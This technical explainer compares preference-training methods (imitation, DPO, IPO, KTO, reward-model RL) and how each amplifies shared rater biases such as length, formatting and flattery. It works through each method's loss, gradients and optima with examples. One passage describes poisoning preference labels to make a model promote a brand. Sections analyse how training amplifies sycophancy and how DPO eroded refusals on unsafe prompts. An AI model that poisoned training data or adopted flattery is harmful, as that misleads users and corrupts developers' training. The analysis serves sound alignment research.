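# Do contrastive preference objectives amplify rater bias more than imitating top-rated outputs?

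## What is being compared, and what counts as amplifying a bias?

In preference training, developers use ratings of answers to change how a language model responds. It comes after pretraining on large amounts of text and, usually, after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The raters may be paid workers, ordinary users or other language models. All of them make mistakes, and some of those mistakes favor the same kinds of answers. Many raters like long answers, neat bullet points and agreement with the user, even when these don't make an answer better.

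Developers can use the same set of ratings to train a model in several ways. Some methods have the model imitate the answers that raters liked. Contrastive objectives raise the probability of liked answers and lower that of disliked ones. Other methods train a separate scoring model on the ratings and optimise against its scores. A method that learns from the difference between two answers might plausibly exaggerate the features that set liked answers apart, including any that reflect mistakes the raters share. Testing this requires a definition of exaggeration, and researchers use the word in two senses.

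### How ratings become training data

A rater normally sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, producing a preference pair in which one answer is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Some interfaces also ask how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, though developers often keep only which answer won before training. Others collect a score for each answer and build the pairs afterwards. Chat applications often ask only for a thumbs up or thumbs down on one answer. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that "chosen" means only better than the alternative shown. Both answers may be wrong, and a model that imitates the chosen ones will imitate their faults too.

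Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model to turn such choices into a numerical target. It gives every answer a hidden score and assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The model has no separate term for a rater's taste, so anything that regularly makes answers win raises their scores as if it were quality.

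The reference model is the model before preference training, and most methods penalise the new model for drifting from it. The standard measure of drift is the KL divergence. For each answer drawn from the trained model, it takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, then averages the results. It is measured in nats, and zero means no change. A trait can come to appear in every answer even when the divergence is quite small. Suppose half of the reference model's answers contain a bullet list, and the trained model always writes one but is otherwise unchanged. Every answer it can still give is twice as probable as before, so the divergence is the logarithm of 2, about 0.69 nats per answer.

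Beta sets the strength of the penalty, and a small beta allows large moves. *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024), for example, used 0.1 for DPO and 0.2 for reinforcement learning. The convention varies between papers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) multiplies the penalty by one over beta, so a large beta allows large moves in its formulas.

### Five training routes

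The simplest method is fine-tuning on chosen answers. Developers keep the preferred answer from each pair, discard the rejected one and run ordinary supervised training, which raises the probability of each word in the preferred answer. The loss does not depend on the rejected answer.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a stronger form of the same idea. The model writes N answers to each prompt, a reward model trained on earlier ratings scores them, and the model learns to imitate the top scorer. Khaki and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt. The imitation step is unchanged, but the selection step optimizes for the reward model's scores. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) warn that the method relies too heavily on those scores because nothing keeps the selection near the reference model. Best-of-N sampling makes the same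 selection when the model is in use, with no further training.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on both answers in a pair. It pushes up the probability of the chosen answer and pushes down that of the rejected one, both relative to a reference model, and it pushes less as the gap between them widens. As Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) recount in *BA-DPO*, the KL-penalised objective used in reinforcement learning has an exact solution, which can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, so DPO needs no separate reward model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO stage that pairs outputs from a 32-billion-parameter model with outputs from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The stated reason is that such pairs remain informative even when the model has nothing more to learn from imitating the better output.

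Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the same pairs and probability ratios as DPO but aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected answers, with a size that depends on beta. It widens the gap if it is below this target and narrows it if it is above. DPO has no such target, so when raters always prefer the same answer in a pair, it can keep widening the gap without limit.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. Lambert describes it as an algorithm for single answers, each with a label such as a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training makes liked answers more probable and disliked ones less probable, relative to the reference model. KTO therefore still contrasts good answers with bad ones, but it can do so across the whole dataset.

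Reward-model RL is the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a reward model to the preference pairs, generally with the Bradley-Terry formula. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the language model towards higher scores under the KL penalty. The raters' tastes influence the trained model only through the reward model, which must extrapolate them to answers no rater saw.

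Despite their names, RSO (statistical rejection sampling optimisation, from Liu and colleagues) and RS-DPO (from Khaki and colleagues) are contrastive methods, not rejection-sampling fine-tuning. RSO samples answers so as to approximate the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, labels pairs of them with a reward model and trains on those pairs with a contrastive loss. RS-DPO samples several answers per prompt, keeps the pairs whose scores differ by more than a threshold and trains on them with DPO. Both use rejection sampling only to supply the pairs, so their results belong with those of the contrastive objectives.

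### What raters get wrong

A tired worker who means to click on the left answer but clicks on the right one has made a random label error. Such errors add noise to the data without systematically favoring one kind of answer. If raters would prefer the better answer 73% of the time and a fifth of all labels flip by chance, the recorded figure falls to about 64%. The better answer still wins most comparisons, and collecting more ratings makes that majority easier to detect.

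Collecting more labels does not remove a bias that raters share. If most people on a panel, comparing two equally good explanations, pick the one with bullet points because it looks more organised, a second panel from the same population will show the same preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this argument about raters who work under stress. Independent errors centred on the right answer fade as labels accumulate, but a persistent lean in one direction remains even when the raters never influence one another. The paper proposes a hypothesis about stress and has no new data, though the statistical argument holds whatever causes the lean. On the Bradley-Terry scale, an answer that is half a point worse in quality but gains 1 point from the bias wins 62% of the time.

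Poisoned labels are deliberate. Someone on a labelling team who wants the finished model to recommend a certain brand might mark every answer that names the brand as the better one. This person doesn't need to share the other raters' taste or outnumber them. A small batch of labels that all favor one rare keyword may be enough, because few honest labels involve that keyword.

There is good evidence of shared biases in real ratings, although no single figure settles their size. Ferrara and colleagues analysed MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 identified people made 30,847 judgments, excluding ties. When one answer had at least one and a half times as many words as the other, the longer one won 73% of the time. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that headings, lists and bold type were also associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher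 on LMArena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, with length held constant. The effect of agreeing with the user looks smaller. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 human-rated pairs and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer won, but no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 points.

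These are correlations, and a longer answer is sometimes the better answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rewrite answers, exaggerating one trait while keeping the rest much the same. In existing training data, when only one of two answers was structured, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In the controlled comparisons, people on average mildly disfavoured the exaggerated versions and split about evenly on flattery. Language models acting as judges picked the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time. So part of what looks like human bias in raw preference data may be a preference for quality that correlates with the trait, and a developer who replaces people with model raters may introduce a stronger bias than the one they wanted to avoid.

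Ratings alone cannot show whether a preference is a bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that a dataset can look the same whether a trait improves answers or every rater overvalues it by the same amount. Calling the preference a bias therefore requires either outside evidence, such as a controlled rewrite, or a decision about what the model ought to do.

### Two baselines

The basic measurement is the trait rate, the share of answers that carry the trait. Length is measured by average word or token count instead. A rise means that the trained model's rate is higher than the reference model's. Amplification, in the stricter sense, means that the trained model's rate is higher than the rate among the chosen answers it was trained on.

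A trait's rate among the chosen answers can differ a good deal from its rate among the reference model's answers, because raters have already selected for or against it. Suppose that 30% of the reference model's answers contain a bullet list, that raters compare independent pairs of those answers, and that an answer with a list beats one without 73% of the time. Both answers contain a list in 9% of pairs, and exactly one does in 42%. The share of chosen answers with a list is therefore 9% plus 73% of 42%, or about 40%. In general, if p is the reference model's rate and w is the trait's win rate in pairs where only one answer has it, the chosen rate exceeds p by p(1 − p)(2w − 1).

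A model that copied this training data perfectly would write lists in 40% of its answers. That is 10 points above the reference model, but the model would have reproduced the raters' preference without amplifying it. A model that wrote lists in 60% of its answers would show a rise of 30 points over the reference model and an amplification of 20 points over the data. A model at 35% would also show a rise over the reference model, even though it had weakened the bias in its data.

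The gap between the baselines can be even wider when the answers come from other models, as in the Instella-MoE recipe. The chosen answers may then contain many lists that the reference model rarely wrote, so plain imitation will greatly increase the use of lists even if the raters had no preference about them. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning and reward-model RL, the sensible baseline is the chosen answers in the original rated pairs. Using the answers that the reward model later selected as the baseline would hide whatever the selection added.

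Most studies of preference training report only how much a trait increases from the starting model, and often call that increase amplification. Shapira and colleagues define the term relative to the base model. Ferrara and colleagues measure from their reference model, which they had already fine-tuned on the answer that most raters chose in each pair. That brings the starting model closer to the data, but one pass of fine-tuning does not necessarily reproduce the data's trait rate. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, report that the rate at which a model abandons a correct answer under pressure from the user rose from 12% to 32%. Their training data contain no overt example of that behaviour, so the chosen answers provide no meaningful rate for comparison. The stricter usage, which compares the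 model with its training data, has a precedent outside language models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite older work on image classifiers that linked gender and activity more strongly than the training images did.

The measured rate also depends on how researchers sample the answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot establish whether a correction removed a bias or moved it to another trait, so researchers have to measure the rate in answers the trained model generates. Even then, common settings for generating text favour likely words, which can inflate the rate and make a model that perfectly copies its training data appear to amplify a bias. In one of Ferrara and colleagues' tests, models signed their answers with a name. The reference model gave names from one group a combined probability of 0.52, but 79%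 of the answers it generated carried such a name.

If two methods start from the same reference model and train on the same pairs, the one that ends with the higher trait rate shows more amplification against either baseline. The choice of baseline is decisive when claiming that a method made raters' bias worse than it was in the data, or when comparing studies that used different data. A reported rise alone could come from a method that only copied the bias in its data.

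## What does each method do with a single rated pair?

Suppose a user asks how to reset a router. One answer gives the right steps, the other gives steps for a different router, and the rater clicks on the second by mistake. The dataset now labels the bad answer "chosen" and the good one "rejected". The amount of harm depends on the method's loss function, the quantity that training lowers. Each training step moves the model's parameters a short way in the direction opposite the gradient, which is the loss's rate of change with respect to those parameters.

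### Losses and gradients

Let c be the answer labeled "chosen" and r the one labeled "rejected". The model in training gives c the probability π(c), and the reference model gives it π₀(c). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or word fragments generated one at a time), so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters being trained.

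Fine-tuning on chosen answers uses the loss −log π(c), which falls only when the chosen answer c becomes more probable. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the same loss, but c is the answer that the reward model scores highest.

DPO depends on how far training has moved the two answers apart, which its margin measures:

m = β × [log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))]

The margin is zero at the start, when the model is identical to the reference model. It is positive if training has favoured c and negative if training has favoured r. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call β log(π/π₀) an implicit reward because it replaces a reward model's score in their derivation. The DPO loss is −log σ(m), which keeps shrinking as m grows.

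IPO replaces this curve with a parabola. On DPO's scale, its loss is (m − ½)², so the target margin is ½. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses this form. The original paper, *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), writes τ for β and has a different constant in front, which doesn't change the shape. Another survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), prints a target of 1, but the original derivation gives ½.

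*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) splits the pair into one liked answer and one disliked answer. It compares each answer's log-ratio with a reference point z, a rough estimate of the model's overall KL divergence from the reference model. For either answer y, let u = β × [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − z]. The loss is 1 − σ(u) if y is liked and σ(u) if it is disliked. Training treats z as a constant. Liked and disliked answers can have different multipliers, both 1 by default.

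A reward model gives each answer a score s, and its loss on a pair is −log σ(d), where d = s(c) − s(r). Reinforcement learning then maximises the average of s(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y that the language model writes.

| Method | Loss on one pair | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers | −log π(c) | −∇log π(c) |
| DPO | −log σ(m) | −β σ(−m) [∇log π(c) − ∇log π(r)] |
| IPO | (m − ½)² | −β (1 − 2m) [∇log π(c) − ∇log π(r)] |
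| KTO, liked answer | 1 − σ(u) | −β σ(u) σ(−u) ∇log π(c) |
| KTO, disliked answer | σ(u) | +β σ(u) σ(−u) ∇log π(r) |
| Reward model | −log σ(d) | −σ(−d) [∇s(c) − ∇s(r)] |

DPO and IPO both push c up and r down, but they differ in how hard they push, as do the other methods in the table. The next table gives the multiplier in each gradient, leaving out β. Its columns are values of m for DPO and IPO, of u for the liked answer under KTO, and of d for the reward model. A negative value means that the label contradicts what the model has learned so far.

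| Method | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| IPO | 9 | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| KTO | 0.018 | 0.105 | 0.25 | 0.105 |
| Reward model | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The values are meaningful mainly as proportions within a row, because developers tune the learning rate separately for each method. For example, Ethayarajh and colleagues find that KTO usually needs a learning rate two to ten times DPO's.

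### One wrong label among many right ones

At the start of DPO training, all margins are zero, so the router pair has the same weight as every correctly labelled pair. Its margin turns negative only because of training on the other pairs. As the model learns from thousands of correct labels to favour accurate instructions, it also comes to favour the accurate router answer, which this pair marks as rejected. With β at 0.1, a margin of −2 is a gap of 20 nats, which takes a shift of only 0.1 nats per token over a 200-token answer.

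By then DPO gives the wrong label a weight of 0.88, while a correct label that the model has already learned, with a margin of +2, gets 0.12, so the wrong label counts about seven times as much. Rafailov and colleagues intended this emphasis. When they removed the weighting, the model could degenerate, and if labels are right, the pairs that the model orders wrongly are the ones worth training on. But a wrong label gets the same weight as a correct one that the model disagrees with equally strongly. Still, the weight never exceeds 1, twice its starting value, however wrong the label is.

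DPO has a second problem with a pair that appears only once. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider two answers, one of which people prefer 80% of the time. If three people rate the pair, there is a 51% chance they all pick the better answer. The data then look unanimous, and the DPO loss is lowest when the other answer has zero probability, whatever β is. Most preference datasets record a single winner for each pair, so every pair looks unanimous, even though the worse answer would win in 20% of pairs like this one. Nothing in the loss limits the damage, though stopping training early does.

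DPO treats a label that reflects a shared bias quite differently. Suppose a rater picks a long, padded answer over a short, better one, and most other raters do the same elsewhere in the data. The model has already learned from those other pairs to prefer longer answers, so the margin on this pair is positive and DPO gives it little weight. The weight of 0.88 now goes to a pair in which a careful rater chose the short answer. Giving surprising labels more weight therefore magnifies isolated mistakes, and if anything it favours the minority of raters who resist a common bias. A shared bias does its harm through thousands of small updates in the same direction, and their total depends on the optimum over the whole dataset.

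### IPO's bound, and what it leaves out

IPO has a reputation for resisting bad labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it avoids over-fitting the preference data because it steers every pair towards a fixed gap, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* repeats the point. The argument holds for a pair considered alone. With β at 0.1, the target gap is 5 nats, far less than the 20 nats of a +2 margin, so IPO's entry at +2 is negative.

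Because IPO's target is fixed, a good answer can stay ranked above a bad one even when the label is wrong. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model favours r over c by more than the target gap, a model that fits the IPO loss perfectly will still rank r above c. If the reference model favoured the correct router instructions by 8 nats, a perfect fit to the wrong label would leave them ahead by 3 nats. DPO would keep pushing the model towards the wrong answer until the order reversed.

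Under IPO, a bad label's influence can grow without limit, contrary to the common account, because IPO bounds only the target margin. The strength of the pull towards that target is 1 − 2m, where m is the current margin, so it rises linearly as the margin falls, from 1 at the start of training to 5 at −2 and 21 at −10. At the same margins, DPO's weight is close to its ceiling. Least-squares fitting has the same problem as IPO, since a single point far from the line can drag the whole fit towards it. Because all prompts share one set of parameters, a strong pull on one mislabelled pair also disturbs the model's answers to other prompts.

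Comparing the two methods at equal margins is somewhat unfair to IPO, though, because IPO keeps its own margins small. If most correctly labelled pairs have margins near +½, a similar pair with its label flipped has a margin near −½. IPO's pull on that pair is twice its starting value, and DPO's pull can also at most double. IPO pulls harder than that only when the margin is unusually far below zero, which can happen with long answers because small differences add up over hundreds of tokens. So IPO is probably safe with ordinary mistakes but more exposed than DPO to a few extreme ones.

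### KTO, imitation and the reward model

KTO is the only method here whose gradient shrinks when a label strongly contradicts the model. The multiplier peaks at 0.25, when the answer's log-ratio equals the reference point, and falls to 0.105 at −2 and 0.018 at −4. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's contribution vanishes at both extremes, under a mild condition on the gradient of its log-probability. They consider this partly beneficial, because a liked answer to which the model now assigns a very low probability may be mislabeled.

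They also acknowledge that the formula can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on a difficult example, so KTO may neglect the examples that would teach the model most. They suggest using a smaller beta and more passes through the data, but both should also give wrong labels more influence. The fading is also gentler than the table may suggest, because KTO measures each answer separately. A gap that DPO would record as a margin of −2 might appear in KTO as −1 for the chosen answer and +1 for the rejected one. At those values the multiplier is 0.197, or 79% of its peak. KTO therefore fades out extreme cases, but an ordinary mislabelled pair keeps most of its influence, and both answers push the model in the wrong direction.

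Fine-tuning on chosen answers gives every pair a multiplier of 1, so the bad router answer counts as much as any good one, regardless of the rest of the data. Pairs with equal multipliers can still have different effects, because ∇log π(c) is larger for tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The gradient on a single token's score is 1 minus the token's probability, or 0.1 for a token at 0.9 and 0.9 for a token at 0.1. A strange answer therefore moves the parameters more than a familiar one. Imitation also has a clear advantage with this pair, because it never trains directly against the good answer. The good answer loses probability only because probabilities must sum to one and because the model generalises from the bad answer.

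Reward-model training weights the wrong label by the same formula as DPO, with the difference in scores replacing the margin. The effect on the language model depends on how the reward model generalises from the pair. If nothing in the text explains why the bad router answer won, the reward model may fit that pair a little and leave its scores for other answers almost unchanged, so the mistake will barely affect the language model. But if the reward model learns to add 0.1 to any answer that mentions holding down a button, the effect is larger. The exact solution to the reinforcement-learning objective makes each answer's probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(s(y)/β). With β = 0.1, every answer that mentions holding down a button, including those about washing machines, becomes 2.7 times as probable relative to the rest.

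Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest why this route may be gentler in practice. Fitting a unanimously labelled pair exactly would require an infinite difference in scores, but developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits. The scores stay moderate, and the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

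### Lowering both answers at once

Imitation makes c more probable, but DPO often does not, even though it favours c over r. The router example has so far assumed that both do. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so it doesn't change if both become ten times less likely. If a reference model gives c a probability of 0.4 and r a probability of 0.1, moving to 0.04 and 0.01 leaves the margin at zero but shifts 0.45 of the total probability to other answers. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this property likelihood underdetermination.

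Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, show its effect on the optimum with a prompt that has only three possible answers. A rater has compared the first two and chosen the first, and nobody has rated the third. The table gives their example and adds another DPO optimum and two IPO optima (for β = 0.5) for comparison.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Unrated |
|---|---|---|---|
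| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers, the only optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO, one optimum | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| DPO, another optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO, one optimum | 0.612 | 0.150 | 0.238 |
| IPO, another optimum | 0.204 | 0.050 | 0.746 |

Imitation has a single solution, which always gives the chosen answer. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the rejected answer's probability goes to zero and the chosen answer's stays above zero. The imitation solution is one of these optima, but so is a model that gives the third, unrated answer 80% of the time. IPO requires the chosen answer to be about 4.1 times as probable as the rejected one but does not constrain the third answer's probability. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) likewise criticizes both losses for controlling the ratio between two answers without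 keeping either near its reference probability.

If the label was wrong and the "rejected" answer was the good one, imitation ends up always giving the bad answer. DPO is certain to eliminate the good answer, but it might not give the bad one often either. Which is worse depends on how good the unrated answer is. KTO is less prone to making a liked answer less probable, since that raises its loss on the answer. Even so, Ethayarajh and colleagues report that too high a learning rate can lower the implied rewards of liked and disliked answers together.

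Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that a separate reward model rules out some of these solutions. In their version of the example, the reference model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. DPO can still put 0.9 on the unrated answer. PPO can't put any probability there, because its solution multiplies the reference probability, which is zero for that answer. They conclude that PPO's solutions are a proper subset of DPO's. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) repeats the example and advises against DPO when the rated answers cover little of what a model might write.

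The proof relies heavily on that zero. But a language model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability, and in that case any DPO optimum is also the PPO solution for some reward model that fits the pair perfectly. In Yin and colleagues' example, PPO would also reach 0.2, 0 and 0.8 if the reward model scored the unrated answer a little above the chosen one. In practice, the methods differ because PPO samples unrated answers during training, so the KL penalty can act on them. In Xu and colleagues' simulation of eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised one unrated answer's probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unrated answers, but the penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

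### Likelihood displacement in practice

A contrastive training loss can fall while the average log-probability of the chosen answers also falls, and experiments show that this often happens. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more probable. IPO had similar effects.

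Their explanation starts from how a language model scores words. The model represents the text so far as one list of numbers and each possible next word as another, then scores each word by how well the two lists align. A DPO step moves the text's representation along the difference between the chosen and rejected words. In a toy example with invented numbers, the first coordinate stands for affirmation and the second for bluntness. Suppose the chosen word is "No" (−2, 1), the rejected word is "Never" (−3, 0), and "Yes" is (2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1), and a step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −3, of "No" by −1 and of "Yes" by +3. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains the most because the subtraction largely cancels the negative meaning that the two rated words share.

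For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two answers. They ranked the pairs in public datasets by this score and trained on groups of 512. Training on the most similar pairs sharply lowered the probability of the chosen answers, while training on the least similar pairs raised it, so displacement is not inevitable. In the high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often the longer one. If that holds generally, DPO has more trouble raising the probability of a chosen answer when the rater picked the shorter answer, against the usual preference for length.

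Razin and colleagues sampled pairs of answers to unsafe prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and trained the model on them with DPO. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so training pushed one refusal down relative to another and shifted probability to answers that complied. A reward model had ranked the refusals, but ranking them at random gave similar results, so the drop did not require biased labels. When the answers in a pair are nearly identical, a new trait in a DPO-trained model may therefore come from this displacement of probability rather than from the raters' taste.

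Researchers disagree about why both probabilities fall. Guo and colleagues attribute it to the loss, which does not push the two probabilities back up once the gap between them is wide enough. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) emphasises the rejected answer. The gradient with respect to an answer's probability is proportional to one over that probability, so the gradient for the rejected answer grows as that answer becomes less likely. When the chosen answer has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.1, the gradient for the rejected answer is four times as large. Both explanations are compatible with Razin and colleagues' geometric account. The loss allows both probabilities to fall, and how the model represents the answers helps determine whether they do and which answers become more likely.

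Imitation cannot cause displacement in this sense, because its loss is the negative average log-probability of the chosen answers, so the average must rise when the loss falls. Individual chosen answers can still lose probability, as can good answers outside the training data. Yin and colleagues compared imitation with DPO on 2,500 programming examples, using models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Imitation steadily raised the probability of the chosen code. DPO lowered the probability of every kind of answer they tracked, most of all the rejected ones, even after a round of imitation.

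A common fix is to add the imitation loss to DPO's. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, this prevented the drop, although discarding the most similar pairs raised refusal rates further. Cho and colleagues note that with common settings (β = 0.1 and an imitation weight of 1), imitation contributes at least ten times as much as DPO to the push on the chosen answer. If the label is wrong, the combined loss would therefore raise the probability of the bad router instructions almost as strongly as plain imitation would, while its DPO term would still push the correct ones down.

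## How large does a small shared bias become at each method's optimum?

The effect of a shared bias depends on the optimum, where training ends once the model has learned from every pair. The optimum is the set of answer probabilities that minimizes a method's loss over the whole dataset. When the bias is simple enough, we can calculate the optimum exactly with a few lines of algebra.

### A 60/40 preference for flattery

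Suppose every answer is either flattering or plain, and the two kinds are equally good. The reference model flatters 30% of the time. Raters compare pairs of independent answers from this model. When exactly one answer in a pair flatters, they choose it 60% of the time. Otherwise they choose at random. The percentages for this example are original calculations from the methods' formulas, not experimental results.

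By the same arithmetic as in the bullet-list example, the share of chosen answers that flatter is 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.6 = 34.2%. A model that imitates the chosen answers perfectly will flatter at that rate. This is 4.2 points above the reference model's rate, but it is not amplification in the strict sense.

On the Bradley-Terry scale, a 60% win rate is a score advantage of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and reward-model RL share an optimum when the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, as it does in this example. That optimum weights each answer by exp(score/β), so the odds of flattery, which start at 3 to 7, grow by a factor of 1.5^(1/β). With β at 1, the odds become 4.5 to 7, and the model flatters 39% of the time. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 58, and the model flatters 96% of the time. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that a β of 0.1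 worked best for DPO in most settings, so 96% is closer to the rate at a typical recipe's optimum.

DPO has only one optimum in this example. The pairs come from the reference model, so every answer that model can give appears in some comparison, and DPO cannot move probability to unrated answers.

IPO replaces the score with a win rate. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives its optimum as the reference probability times exp(W/τ), rescaled, where W is the answer's chance of beating a random answer from the model that supplied the pairs. A flattering answer is paired with another flattering answer 30% of the time and wins half of those comparisons. It wins 60% of the rest, so its W is 0.57. A plain answer's W is 0.47. The difference of 0.1 raises the log-odds of flattery by 0.1/τ. When τ is 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of e, about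 2.7, and the model flatters 54% of the time.

The table repeats these calculations for other degrees of bias. Each column gives the share of mixed pairs in which raters choose the flattering answer.

| Flattery rate at the optimum | 55% | 60% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers | 32.1% | 34.2% | 40.5% | 51.0% |
| DPO or reward-model RL, β = 1 | 34.4% | 39.1% | 56.3% | 100% |
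| DPO or reward-model RL, β = 0.1 | 76.1% | 96.1% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 41.4% | 53.8% | 83.9% | 98.5% |

Even a weak bias has a large effect under DPO at the usual β of 0.1. If raters preferred the flattering response 56% of the time, about the most that Sharma and colleagues' estimates allow for any single trait, flattering responses would make up 32.5% of outputs under imitation and 83% under DPO.

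IPO amplifies the bias much less than DPO at the same coefficient, mostly because the two methods measure the score gap on different scales. Near an even split, one extra percentage point in the win rate adds about 0.04 to the gap that DPO uses and 0.01 to the gap that IPO uses. Dividing τ by four nearly removes the difference, with IPO giving 95.9% at τ = 0.025 and DPO giving 96.1% at β = 0.1.

The methods diverge when raters nearly all agree. The Bradley-Terry score gap grows without limit as agreement approaches 100%, and the step from 98% to 99% adds as much to it as the step from 50% to 67%. When raters are unanimous, DPO's optimal policy therefore always flatters, whatever the value of β, just as it did for a single unanimous pair. IPO uses win rates, which can't exceed 1, so its shift never exceeds 0.5/τ. Setting τ to 1 can hold flattery to 41% even when every rater prefers it.

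### KTO and the majority's answer

KTO responds to a 60/40 split differently. Ethayarajh and colleagues compare it with DPO on a prompt that has only two possible answers. A share p of the labels, more than half, prefers answer a, and the rest prefer answer b. Their Theorem 4.3 states that DPO's optimum still gives b more often if

p^(1/β) × π₀(a) < (1 − p)^(1/β) × π₀(b),

where π₀ is the reference model's probability. In other words, a strong enough initial habit can outweigh the majority. KTO's update, by contrast, always makes a more likely relative to b. That part of the theorem assumes that liked and disliked answers have equal weight and that the reference point z stays fixed during each update.

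The theorem is about the direction of an update, but its proof also determines where training ends. The derivative of the loss has the same sign at every ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so training cannot converge to a mix of the two. A model trained to convergence with KTO always gives the majority's answer, whatever β is.

In the flattery example, raters like 57% of the flattering answers they see and 47% of the plain ones. Training therefore pushes flattering answers up more often than down, does the reverse for plain answers, and has its optimum at 100% flattery. A 51/49 split would have the same optimum but approach it more slowly. DPO at β = 1 meets the theorem's condition, since 0.6 × 0.3 is less than 0.4 × 0.7, and plain answers stay in the majority at 61%. At β = 0.1, the reference model has little influence, and plain answers would stay in the majority only if it flattered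 less than 1.7% of the time.

Ethayarajh and colleagues present the result as an advantage of KTO, which it is when rater errors are random. Suppose answer a is correct and 40% of raters picked b by accident. KTO's optimum always gives the correct answer, while DPO's optimum at β = 1, with a reference model that gave the correct answer 30% of the time, gives it only 39% of the time. But the calculation is the same if a is the flattering answer and the 60% who picked it are biased. KTO's optimum then always gives the flattering answer, even though only 60% of raters picked it. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their impact statement, where they note that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. Raheja and Pochhi describe a similar outcome, which they call preference collapse, for reward maximisation with no KL penalty.

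Two of the theorem's conditions, equal weighting and the restriction to two answers, matter in practice. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving liked answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of disliked ones. At 1.33 times, plain answers in the example also get more upward push than downward, and flattery can settle below 100%. With more than two answers, if the plain ones vary in quality, the best of them may win more than half of their comparisons. KTO would then raise their probability too, so some plain answers would remain.

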